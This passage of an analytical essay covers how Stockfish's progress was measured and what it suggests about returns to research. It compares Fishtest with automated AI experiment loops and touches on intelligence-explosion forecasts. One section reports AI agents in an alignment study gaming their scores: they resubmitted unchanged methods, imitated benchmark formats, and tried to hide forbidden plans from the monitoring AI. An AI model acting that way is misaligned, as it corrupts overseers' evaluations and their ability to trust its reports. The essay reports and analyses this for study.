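The measured gain also depends on the rating program. Modern Times reported in *Stockfish 15* that version 15 gained 46 Elo when Bayeselo rated a set of games of Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions, and 56 Elo when Ordo rated the same games.

Adding up the gains of successive versions introduces another error. The matches for versions 9 and 10 and the announcement for version 11 give a total of 69 + 66 + 50 = 185 Elo, but the same announcement put version 11 only 150 Elo above version 8, the version that lost to AlphaZero. The Elo formula assumes that rating differences add, which is not exactly true for engines that draw many of their games.

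The problem is probably worse for single patches. For version 15, the Stockfish developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200. They announced a gain of 36 Elo over version 14, or 0.18 Elo per change kept. Some of the 200 were probably simplifications, but if only 50 had been standard patches with an apparent gain of 2 Elo each, the sum would have been 100 Elo. Selection bias, overlap between patches and small losses from simplifications can account for such a gap. Matches between releases include all these effects, so they are a much better basis for the three sums than the numbers in commit messages.

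### Old engines on new computers

Nearly all the gains so far were measured in matches between versions running on equal hardware, so they reflect software alone. Stockfish users also bought faster computers over these years. In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for experiments that would separate the effects of software and hardware. He wanted to know how easily software improves with more research.

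Christiano, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), distinguished three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. To isolate the third, he proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one. The first would run the old engine on the hardware of its day and measure how little computing power the new engine needs to beat it. The second would run the new engine on modern hardware and measure how much computing power the old engine needs to catch up. If the new software is simply better, the ratio of the old engine's computing power to the new engine's should be about the same in both matches. If it is mainly better at using fast machines, the ratio should be much larger in the second.

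*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) had already reported something close to the first match. Hippke simulated slower computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8 could search, and calibrated the results with 10,000 matches against older engines and slower copies of Stockfish 8. The program was rated about 3400 on a 2019 machine and 2850, the level of world champion Garry Kasparov, at 68 million instructions a second. An Intel 486 processor from 1994 could run about 70 million, so an ordinary desktop computer with the software of 2016 could have matched Kasparov three years before IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat him.

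Hippke concluded that better software was worth up to about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. He estimated that his figures for computing power were off by less than 50%, which hardly matters for such large factors. However, he kept memory constant, although a real 486 would have had much less. The advantage of better software also shrank on the slowest machines, where no program can search far enough to play well. In a follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would play at about 3000 Elo on a typical 1997 PC.

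For the second match, Hippke first tried Rebel 6, a strong engine of the 1990s. Modern Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which showed only that the gap was too large to measure. He then matched Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13 and found that version 3 needed 32 times as much computing power to play as well. A good desktop processor searched about 10 million positions a second in 2013 and about 78 million in 2021, roughly 8 times as many. Giving version 3 8 times as much computing power closed 189 Elo of the gap.

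He divided these 189 Elo by the two figures for the whole gap, 631 in self-play and 379 on the CCRL list, and concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50% of the progress and software 50 to 70%. But both gaps were measured in games on equal hardware, so they come entirely from software, and the hardware gain must be added to them. A user who replaced both the 2013 engine and the 2013 processor would have gained about 379 + 189 = 568 Elo on the CCRL scale, a third of it from hardware.

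Measuring progress in computing power avoids the distortions of Elo. The better software was worth a 32-fold increase in computing power, or five doublings, and the better hardware an 8-fold increase, or three doublings. By this measure, hardware contributed three eighths of the progress and software five eighths. The two calculations agree fairly well that about one third came from hardware and two thirds from software.

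The self-play figure of 631 Elo does not fit the experiment. The first three doublings closed 189 Elo of the gap, or 63 each. If the gap had been 631 Elo on the same scale, the last two doublings would have had to close 221 each, but a doubling normally adds less Elo as an engine gets stronger. This is further evidence that self-play exaggerated Stockfish's progress.

The uncertainty in Hippke's numbers is also larger than he stated. He gave a range of 30 to 35 for the factor of 32, but the match in his example lasted only 100 rounds. With one game per round, the error for two nearly equal opponents is almost 50 Elo either way, equivalent to a factor of about 1.7 in computing power. He may have reduced this error by combining many such matches, since he tried a wide range of times. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the project's later matches suggest that newer versions have a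 larger advantage in slower games.

An earlier estimate by Hippke, in the comments on Christiano's post, attributed 70% of the improvement to software and 30% to hardware. He assumed that Stockfish had gained 700 Elo in eight years at constant hardware speed and that faster computers had added 375 Elo, at 70 Elo per doubling. His result is close to the corrected split, but his calculation contains an error. He said computing power had grown by a factor of 400, but a gain of 375 Elo at that rate implies a factor of about 40. A factor of 400 would have added about 600 Elo and made the shares nearly equal.

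None of these experiments fully separates software from hardware, because some software helps only on fast machines. Hippke found that Leela, with its large network, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach 3000 Elo on 1990s hardware, although it could outplay classical engines on modern machines. Stockfish's network is far smaller, but its speed depends on AVX2 instructions. On an older machine, the network would have slowed the search much more, and some or all of the 93 Elo gain would have disappeared. Yet the whole gain counts as software progress when engines are compared on modern hardware.

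## Estimates of how much progress extra testing buys

Matches between old and new versions show how much Stockfish improved, but not how much faster it would have improved with more tests. Erdil and colleagues estimated this by comparing the growth of Stockfish's efficiency with the number of tests Fishtest completed each day. Their results imply that doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31%.

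### Measuring output and input

Their measure of output, A, is efficiency. If a new version needs half as much computing power as an old one to play equally well, A has doubled. They took Stockfish's Elo gains from the project's regression tests, which gave them 255 data points, and converted a gain of d Elo into an efficiency factor:

efficiency factor = exp(d/143)

A gain of 10 Elo is then equivalent to 7% more computing power, and a gain of 99 Elo to double the computing power. This conversion rate matches Stockfish's measurement from early 2020 that a 1% speedup is worth 1.43 Elo at long time control.

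The paper measures input, I, as the number of tests per day. It gives the period of the record as 2013 to 2024, although its reference list dates the downloads to July 2023.

### The law of motion

To connect input with output, they used an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy:

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left-hand side is the growth rate of efficiency, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when developers run more tests at once. If λ were 1, doubling the tests would double the pace. The exponent β determines how much harder further improvements become as the engine gets better.

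The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research. Suppose tests and efficiency both grow at steady rates for a long time. The right-hand side of the equation must then stay constant, so the effect of the additional tests has to cancel the effect of the increasing difficulty:

λ × growth rate of tests = β × growth rate of efficiency

Efficiency therefore grows r times as fast as the number of tests.

| | Best estimate | Standard error |
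|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 |

### What the estimates mean

Doubling the number of tests multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.392, or 1.31. Running ten times as many multiplies it by 10^0.392, or about 2.5, so each test contributes only a quarter as much. Doubling the rate of progress would take almost six times as many tests. The standard error of λ leaves a wide range for the effect of doubling the number of tests, from about 18% to 46% faster progress.

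One plausible reason for these diminishing returns is that contributors probably test their most promising ideas first, so extra capacity goes to weaker ideas or to more variants of the same one. Patches tested at the same time may also bring overlapping gains. The estimate of λ combines these effects and can't show which matters most.

At this value of β, each doubling of efficiency slows further progress by 28% if the number of tests stays the same. To maintain the same rate of progress, developers would need 2.3 times as many tests after each doubling.

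Suppose Stockfish is gaining 50 Elo a year and the number of tests changes once, then stays constant. Solving the equation gives these gains:

| Tests per day | Initial pace | Gain after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50 Elo a year | 46 | 182 | 294 |
| Doubled | 66 Elo a year | 59 | 222 | 348 |
| Ten times as many | 123 Elo a year | 103 | 335 | 490 |

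After ten years, the engine with ten times as many tests has gained only two thirds more Elo than the engine whose number of tests is unchanged, because it reached the harder improvements sooner. But it takes about four years to gain the 294 Elo that the other engine gains in ten.

Forecasts of self-accelerating AI research depend on a different case, in which research input grows in proportion to efficiency. Stockfish has no such feedback, because a stronger engine still takes as long to play a test game. With that feedback, the growth rate would be proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^(−0.084). Progress would slow very gradually, with each doubling of efficiency taking 6% longer than the one before. After ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, the next would take 1.8 times as long as the first.

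If r were above 1, each doubling would take less time than the last, and the equation would give infinite efficiency after a finite time. The standard error implies a 95% range for r of about 0.53 to 1.12, so Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a value above 1. If λ stays at its best estimate, each doubling takes 27% longer than the last at the low end of that range and 3% less time at the high end.

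### Why dividing the growth rates gives 2.4

A simpler way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of output by that of input. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23% a year, which gives 0.55/0.23, or about 2.4. This is almost three times the estimate from the full model.

The division works only if both quantities have grown steadily long enough to reach the balance described above. Stockfish was far from that balance in 2013, when many easy improvements remained, and it gained over 200 Elo in Fishtest's first year. Efficiency would have grown even if the number of tests had stayed constant, and dividing by zero growth in tests would have made r infinite.

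According to the full model, 23% annual growth in tests can sustain only 19% annual growth in efficiency. If these are continuous growth rates, 19% corresponds to 27 Elo a year, while the observed 55% corresponds to 79 Elo a year. The naive method assumes the fast early progress could continue indefinitely.

The 93 Elo gained from the first network in 2020 explains little of the difference. Without it, efficiency would have grown by about 49% a year over the decade, and the naive ratio would still be 2.1.

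### Random jumps and the evidence that tests matter

The equation describes smooth growth, but Stockfish's progress was uneven. Erdil and colleagues therefore added random changes drawn from a stable distribution. Stable distributions include the bell curve, but most of them produce large changes much more often. The researchers chose one whose large jumps go upwards. Even so, jumps like the one in 2020 were uncommon in simulations of the model.

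In a model with only bell-curve noise, a single huge gain like NNUE can distort the estimates of β and λ. But in the chosen model, more tests make jumps of any given size more frequent, and doubling the tests would bring a jump like NNUE 31% more often. This is a problem because NNUE came from shogi, and there is no good reason to think that more chess tests would have made it more likely to arrive.

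The paper also compares its model with one in which λ is zero, so that progress depends on the efficiency already reached but not on the amount of testing. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the two models fit the data, gave a p-value of about 0.004. If the number of tests had no influence, an improvement in fit at least this large would occur about four times in a thousand.

As a second check, they used cross-validation, fitting both models to the first 80% of the data and comparing their predictions for the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the model that included tests. This is modest evidence, and it depends on where they split the data. They included the 2020 jump in the first part because otherwise both models would have predicted almost no large jumps, and the result would have depended mainly on which one was less wrong about that jump.

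The evidence is still better than for the US economy, where the same kind of test gave a p-value of 0.13. Since 1948, the number of US researchers and the level of productivity had risen so closely together that 66 yearly observations provided only about as much information for separating β from λ as three independent ones would. Fishtest's activity varied more independently of Stockfish's efficiency, which made it possible to estimate the two exponents separately.

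The standard errors assume that the model is right. Erdil and colleagues warn that different assumptions about the noise can change β, λ and r substantially, but for Stockfish they report estimates under only one set of noise assumptions. The uncertainty about r is therefore larger than 0.15.

### The conversion from Elo to computing power

The constant of 143 matters more than it may seem to. Changing it stretches or shrinks every efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale, which leaves λ unchanged but changes β. As a result, r is inversely proportional to the constant. The measurements of speed and strength in earlier sections would give these values:

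| Basis for the conversion | Elo per doubling of computing power | Constant | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish at STC, early 2020 | 146 | 210 | 0.56 |
| Stockfish at LTC, early 2020 (used in the study) | 99 | 143 | 0.825 |
| Stockfish at LTC, August 2023 | 76 | 110 | 1.07 |
| Chess programs from 1957 to 2019 | 73 | 105 | 1.12 |

The choice of measurement alone can therefore move r from well below 1 to slightly above it.

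Extra computing power adds less Elo when the engine already searches deeply, so no single constant is right for the whole period. In the forum thread *Elo points gain from doubling time*, one participant estimated that doubling Komodo's time from 3 to 6 seconds a move added 90 Elo, while doubling it from 30 to 60 seconds added 70. Data in another thread, *Doubling of time control*, show a gain of 144 Elo from the first doubling and 133 from the second. A 50 Elo gain by a recent version of Stockfish therefore probably represents a larger improvement in efficiency than the same gain in 2013.

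Direct matches support this. The table compares the study's formula with Hippke's result for versions 3 and 13 and the Stockfish project's estimate for versions 14 and 17 at short time control (STC).

| | Version 3 to 13 | Version 14 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Years between releases | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| Elo gain in the project's tests | 631 | 165 |
| Efficiency factor from the study's formula | 83 | 3.2 |
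| Efficiency factor from direct matches | 32 | 6 |
| Yearly growth from the formula | 56% | 36% |
| Yearly growth from direct matches | 44% | 57% |

The formula makes progress appear to slow, while the direct matches suggest it sped up. I think this is the most serious problem with the estimate, because β measures how much progress slows as the engine improves. With a better conversion, β would probably be smaller and r larger, perhaps above 1. Two comparisons under different conditions aren't enough to calculate a new value, and Hippke's factor of 32 is uncertain. But even a factor of 54, near the top of its plausible range, would mean growth of only 51% a year in the earlier period.

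### What the number of tests leaves out

The input measure also has errors, and they aren't all in the same direction. Counting tests gives short and long tests the same weight, but tests have become much longer as the developers narrowed the SPRT bounds. If the average test became four times as long over the decade, as the longest expected first stage did, Fishtest's use of computing power grew by about 37% a year instead of 23%. If the two measures rose in step, r would fall to about 0.5.

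Developers' time may have grown more slowly than the number of tests. The number of developers counted by the Chess Programming Wiki grew by about 13% a year between 2018 and 2024. If developers' ideas were the input that mattered, the same rough scaling would put r near 1.5. The counts don't show how many hours anyone worked, so this estimate is even less reliable than the one for computing power.

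Counting tests also leaves out the work of training networks. If that work grew faster than the number of tests, the study overestimates r. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a young field, a narrow measure of input, such as the number of people working on the leading engines, often grows faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. This faster growth lowers the estimate of r.

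The rate of progress can also affect the amount of testing. When the maintainers merged the network in August 2020, contributors had many promising ideas for adapting the search to it. If they submitted more tests for that reason, tests and progress would rise together in the data, and the estimate of λ would be too high. When progress becomes difficult, contributors may also try more variants of each idea, and the study would then underestimate the value of testing.

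Economists deal with this problem by looking for something that changes the input for reasons unrelated to how promising the research is. For example, a company might lend Fishtest a thousand idle computers for a month. Erdil and colleagues found no suitable source of such changes, so they could not tell how much of the relationship was causal.

The estimate also provides little evidence about very large increases in testing. At 23% a year, the number of tests grows only about tenfold in a decade. The equation puts no limit on how much research can run in parallel, so it implies that enough tests could produce any amount of progress in a day. But on Fishtest, some steps have to happen in order, however many computers are available.

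### How later work has used the figure

The same paper estimates r for four other kinds of software, with central values of 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. Each estimate combines a single average rate of improvement with the number of people publishing in the field. Epoch AI therefore gave more weight to chess and called the chess result weak evidence against runaway growth if AI research resembles the development of chess engines.

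Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists the chess value as 0.8 but makes the opposite choice, treating computer vision as more relevant to the most advanced AI systems. Its own estimate for AI software is roughly 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 if the supply of computing power stops growing. Both choices are reasonable, since chess has better data and computer vision is closer to advanced AI.

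Forethought's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), starts from the computer vision value of 1.4. It raises this value to account for new capabilities and improvements made after the initial training, then lowers it to account for fixed hardware and improvements becoming harder to find, which gives a median of 1.2. The same proportional adjustments would turn the chess value into about 0.7, so the choice of starting value determines whether the median is above or below 1.

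The follow-up also uses a higher estimate of the gain from parallel work. Its λ of 0.6 means that doubling both the researchers and their computing power speeds up progress by 52%, compared with 31% for doubling the tests on Fishtest.

Anson Ho, who co-wrote the chess study, later wrote *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* with Parker Whitfill. The paper estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but not for chess. Its central estimates based on the number of published papers are all above 1. Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing power, and the growth rates they give imply an r of about 0.96.

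They then considered what happens if AI systems supply more researchers but the computing power for experiments stays fixed. In their example, computing power accounts for two thirds of research input, so the effective r falls by two thirds and all their estimates drop below 1. Similarly, more ideas for Fishtest without more computers would only lengthen the queue of tests.

Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers would now learn more from experiments than from further analysis of historical data. They suggest, among other things, giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they achieve. Fishtest could run a similar experiment by varying its capacity at random from month to month, which would remove the doubt about cause and effect. But Stockfish gains only about 3.5 Elo a month (42 a year), and by the study's estimate doubling the tests would add about 1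 Elo to that. A match of 40,000 games has an error of about 2 Elo, so the experiment would probably have to run for years.

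## Automated experiment loops in machine learning

Several groups in machine learning now run experiments much as Fishtest does. Someone proposes a small change to a program, a computer scores it, and the change stays if the score improves. In the newer systems, the changes are proposed by AI agents, which are language models that write and run code on their own. The score usually comes from a training run or a benchmark instead of a chess match. The kind of score affects how noisy the results are and how easily a change can raise the score without being a real improvement.

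### Racing to train a small language model

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that the researcher Keller Jordan started, is probably the project most similar to Fishtest. According to the project's page, *Modded-NanoGPT*, contestants look for the fastest way to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, to a loss of 3.28 on eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors (GPUs). The loss measures how badly the model predicts text that it did not see in training.

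In early 2024 this training took the equivalent of 45 minutes. Contestants had reduced it to 3 minutes by January 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. They made little progress from then until July, then cut the time by another 20% in three months. djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, reports a record of 81.2 seconds, about 33 times as fast as the original code.

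The gains have become smaller, as they have in Stockfish. The 21 records up to January 2025 cut the training time by an average of about an eighth each. Later, after dozens of failed experiments, djdumpling and two classmates cut it by 0.6 seconds, or 0.7%. They added small adjustable gates to the part of the model that relates words to each other, which improved the model enough to reach a loss of 3.28 with 30 fewer training steps.

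Two runs of the same code end with slightly different losses. The rules of early 2025, in *modded nanogpt*, therefore require enough runs to show that the average loss is at most 3.28, at a significance level of 1%. Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 0.0015 between runs and averages 3.279. The number of runs needed is about

(2.33 × 0.0015 / 0.001)² ≈ 12

These runs take 81 seconds each on eight GPUs, or just over two GPU-hours in total. So few runs are enough because each gives a loss averaged over a large amount of text, whereas a chess game gives only a win, a draw or a defeat.

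The rule doesn't fix the number of runs in advance. A contestant who keeps adding runs until the result is significant therefore has the same advantage as the tester in Laskos's simulation, who checked a match every 1,000 games. OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a similar contest with a ten-minute limit on training, also requires an entry to beat the current best by at least 0.005 nats (a unit of loss), according to its guide, *record submissions*. A minimum gain keeps out many flukes, but it also keeps out small real improvements, which make up most of Stockfish's patches.

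### AI agents in the speedrun

In one track of the speedrun, contestants may change only the optimizer, which adjusts the model's weights during training, and some related settings. They compete to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company let two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, work on this track for two weeks. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours, an average of 1.4 per run. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990, and Codex reached it in 2,950.

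The agents took many of their best ideas from people. Both of their final versions used Contra-Muon, an optimizer change by a human contestant. Claude found it only because a restart made it look at the public submissions again. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check what an agent was doing. In its first session, Claude spent about 22 hours in total waiting for instructions, although it had been told to keep working.

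The agents also gave up on some ideas too early. When they tried a new optimizer, they did not always retune the learning rate first, so they sometimes tested it with settings that suited the old one. Prime Intellect suspects this is why they dropped an optimizer called SOAP in the first session, though both final versions used it. Drost's chess network had likewise seemed too weak until Schmidt repaired the programs around it.

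### Keeping a change after one short run

In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, released in early 2026, an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the edit if the model then needs fewer bits, on average, to encode each byte of unseen text. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, the agent runs twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight. In Karpathy's runs, it kept 15 of 83 changes on a single GPU and 29 of 276 on eight GPUs.

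In a 10.5-hour session that adlrocha describes, the agent improved the score by 2.82%. The largest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment of its weights. Smaller batches allow more adjustments in five minutes, so the gain may depend on the time limit. The loop has no slower second stage, like Fishtest's, to check for this. As adlrocha points out, the results also apply only to the machine that produced them.

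Twelve five-minute experiments fill an hour, so each change gets only one run and the agent can't tell a gain from luck. A simple calculation shows how many worthless changes it might keep. Suppose that no change has any effect and that the agent keeps every change that beats the best score so far. The first change has a 1/2 chance of beating the original code. The second has to be the best of three results, which has a chance of 1/3, and so on. Over 83 changes, the expected number kept is

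1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/84 ≈ 4

and over 276 changes it is about 5. Karpathy's agent kept roughly four to six times as many, so luck can't explain most of them, but a few may contribute nothing. A lucky score also makes the search harder, because every later change has to beat it. On Fishtest the official version plays new games in each test, so one patch's luck does not affect the next.

Programmers have used the same kind of loop outside machine learning. Willison (2026) reports that Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, applied a variant of it to Liquid, the company's open-source template software. Dozens of small optimizations made Liquid 53% faster.

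### Many versions instead of one

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve stores many programs and their scores in a database, rather than building on a single official version (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). It gives a language model some of these programs and prompts it for a change, then runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the database.

Unlike Fishtest, AlphaEvolve deliberately preserves variety. A program with a mediocre score and an unusual design can stay in the database until a later change makes it useful.

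The user supplies the program that calculates the score, and in many tasks the score has no noise. For example, AlphaEvolve searched for a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using as few multiplications of single numbers as possible. Anyone can check a proposed method exactly, so one test is enough. The best general method known since 1969 needed 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

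AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals, whereas its predecessor FunSearch needed millions. Novikov and colleagues therefore consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on each AlphaEvolve proposal. Users can also set up several rounds of tests, so that only programs that pass the easy ones go on to the hard ones. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, a run of the commercial version tests 100 programs by default and 100,000 at most.

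Google now uses some of the resulting changes throughout the company. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that a new scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another change made a matrix routine 23% faster and reduced the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. A 23% speedup saves about 19% of a routine's running time, so this routine must have taken up roughly 5% of the training time. Google DeepMind (2026) later reported that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These figures come from the developer and cover only successes it selected, so they don't show how often such a search fails.

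They also leave out the work of designing a good score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that the mathematicians and other experts it studied spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Stockfish's developers never had this problem, because the rules of chess determine who wins.

### Correcting the behaviour of language models

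In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a similar loop on ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 and shared their results on a forum.

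Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

and combined the shares by their geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 20% of three gaps scores 37%. One that closes 90%, 90% and 0% scores zero, so an agent cannot make up for failure on one benchmark by doing very well on the others.

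The agents proposed 1,601 methods. At 30 minutes of training each, these would take about 800 GPU-hours. The top method for each of the ten behaviours also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then applied one of the leading methods for each behaviour to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement persisted.

For comparison, 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 methods. Even if all 150 were equally good, chance would put the top score about 2.6 standard deviations above their average. Chen and colleagues give the same reasons for not treating this as a direct comparison.

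The agents benefited from seeing one another's work. In a trial on the tendency to agree with users, removing the forum where they shared it reduced the score from 23.3% to 17.1%, although each figure comes from a single run. Starting from human ideas made no clear difference.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours testing more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and raised the model's score in simulated conversations to 65%. After Anthropic's full training, the released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72%.

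### Two changes compared with a Stockfish patch

The table follows Claude's optimizer record and one of the alignment methods through the steps that Hirsch's null-move patch took on Fishtest.

| Step | Stockfish patch | Optimizer record | Alignment method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes it | A volunteer developer | An AI agent, often using human ideas | One of five AI agents |
| Check before the test | A person approves the request | Staff look in occasionally | An AI monitor reads the code |
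| First score | Results of fast games | Training steps needed to reach the target loss | Gap closed on three to five benchmarks |
| How it handles noise | Tens of thousands of games and an SPRT | Repeated runs, 31 for one result | Usually one training run per method |
| Second stage | Slower games | None at a larger scale | Unseen benchmark, simulated conversations and a larger model |
| Removal of useless parts | Separate tests for simplifications | Pruning rounds, about 5% of all runs | No separate step |

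Fishtest uses most of its computing power to distinguish a gain of about 1 Elo from no gain. The alignment agents could rely on single runs because their best methods improved the scores by large amounts. If they had to refine an already good method through hundreds of tiny gains, they would need a procedure much closer to Fishtest's.

The alignment study's second stage is more demanding than Stockfish's, because a method has to work on different questions and a different model, while a patch plays the same game at a slower speed. Chen and colleagues took the leading methods and chose the one that did best on the unseen benchmark for use in the simulated conversations. They made no choices based on the conversations, so the result there is unbiased, much like the result of a fixed-length match played after a patch has passed its SPRT.

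A method also had to preserve the model's general abilities. The researchers rejected it only if the whole 95% confidence interval for any of three ability tests lay below the original model's. Like Fishtest's looser bounds for simplifications, this rule can let several small losses pass unnoticed.

The largest difference may be in who removes useless changes. On Fishtest, contributors can get a patch merged by deleting code that doesn't help. Prime Intellect's agents rarely tried this on their own, but Prime Intellect removed the parts of each optimizer one at a time and tested what remained. On Claude's final version, this saved about 20 steps, a third of its lead over the human baseline, because some parts had been making it worse. The alignment agents' methods also became more complicated over time for all ten behaviours. Later methods scored higher, but among methods from the same stage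 of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed, so some of the added complexity was probably useless.

Fishtest's bounds would protect Stockfish fairly well from large numbers of bad AI-written patches. If an agent submitted 1,000 patches that had no effect, on average fewer than one would pass both stages. But the first-stage tests alone would use about 150 years of processor time, so the people who approve tests would have to reject most of the patches.

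### Scores that can be gamed

Chess games are unlikely to show a false gain, because the opponent will take advantage of any serious weakness. Even a version that exploits quirks of its almost identical opponent still has to beat a very strong engine.

Benchmarks are easier to game because they are fixed sets of questions, and a model can learn the style of the questions without changing how it behaves elsewhere. When the alignment agents worked with only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues therefore used several benchmarks, hid the test questions and rejected any method whose training data came from a benchmark or a stronger model.

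The agents sometimes cheated. The researchers had an AI monitor read the full record of each attempt and confirmed 39 cases among the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approved their code. Some cases fit more than one category. The only cheating that reached the top three on a leaderboard was a resubmission.

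The 2.4% includes only the cases the monitor found. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation itself. Resubmission, at least, has a simple remedy. Fishtest already limits the number of repeated attempts and requires a second test.

A test is also harder to game when it is hidden and varied. Clark, in *Import AI*, describes FrontierML, a set of 21 machine-learning tasks in which agents choose their own data and methods and pay for computing from a small budget. The agents see only a few examples, and the final test uses a large hidden set that differs from those examples. With $200 per task, Claude Opus 5.5 raised the average score by 58.8 points and a human researcher raised it by 66.1. With $10, Claude gained 45.4 points and the human gained 56. Agents can therefore do fairly well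 even when they have to choose the approach themselves, as long as a computer can score the result.

### Research without a cheap score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without such a score. They took the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The second was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike its training data.

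For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for language model use and additional money for GPUs to write a paper good enough for the conference. The researchers who wrote the original paper graded the result. They gave the agent's two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The researchers had asked their collaborators for predictions, and nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

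The agents failed mainly at choosing and interpreting experiments. They began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original researchers' own, but tested them on small or artificial data and abandoned them after weak results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Neither agent spent even half of its budget for language models.

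The agents received feedback but used it badly. An AI reviewer read their drafts, raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with a better idea. A series of rejections also gives less guidance than a Fishtest match, because a match shows which of two versions is stronger. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewer could recognise a good paper, because neither agent produced one.

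Human judgement is a noisy score too. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which separate NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. A researcher can't get thousands of expert reviews of every small revision and average out this noise.

A repeat of the second experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ended in much the same way, except that this agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days. The evidence still covers only two research questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some team members were also known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. Developers have since released stronger models, so the results are better evidence of where this kind of research is difficult for agents than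 of what agents can do now.

Experts could see that these papers were bad, but Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about research whose errors neither people nor AI systems notice. They argue that this could happen in AI safety even if no agent cheats, because many safety tasks require judgements that are hard to check. Researchers might then wrongly conclude that a dangerous system was safe. By contrast, if Stockfish's tests miss a mistake, the developers can still find it by playing another match.

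## Whether the chess case carries over to frontier AI development

Stockfish's developers can settle almost any disagreement by playing more games. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, rarely have a test that is as conclusive or takes as little computing power. Fishtest works because everyone accepts the same measure of strength, each trial takes little computing power, gains from separate patches mostly add up, results from fast games usually hold in slow ones, and strangers can share the work. AI research meets each of these conditions only in part.

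### Christiano's argument and its critics

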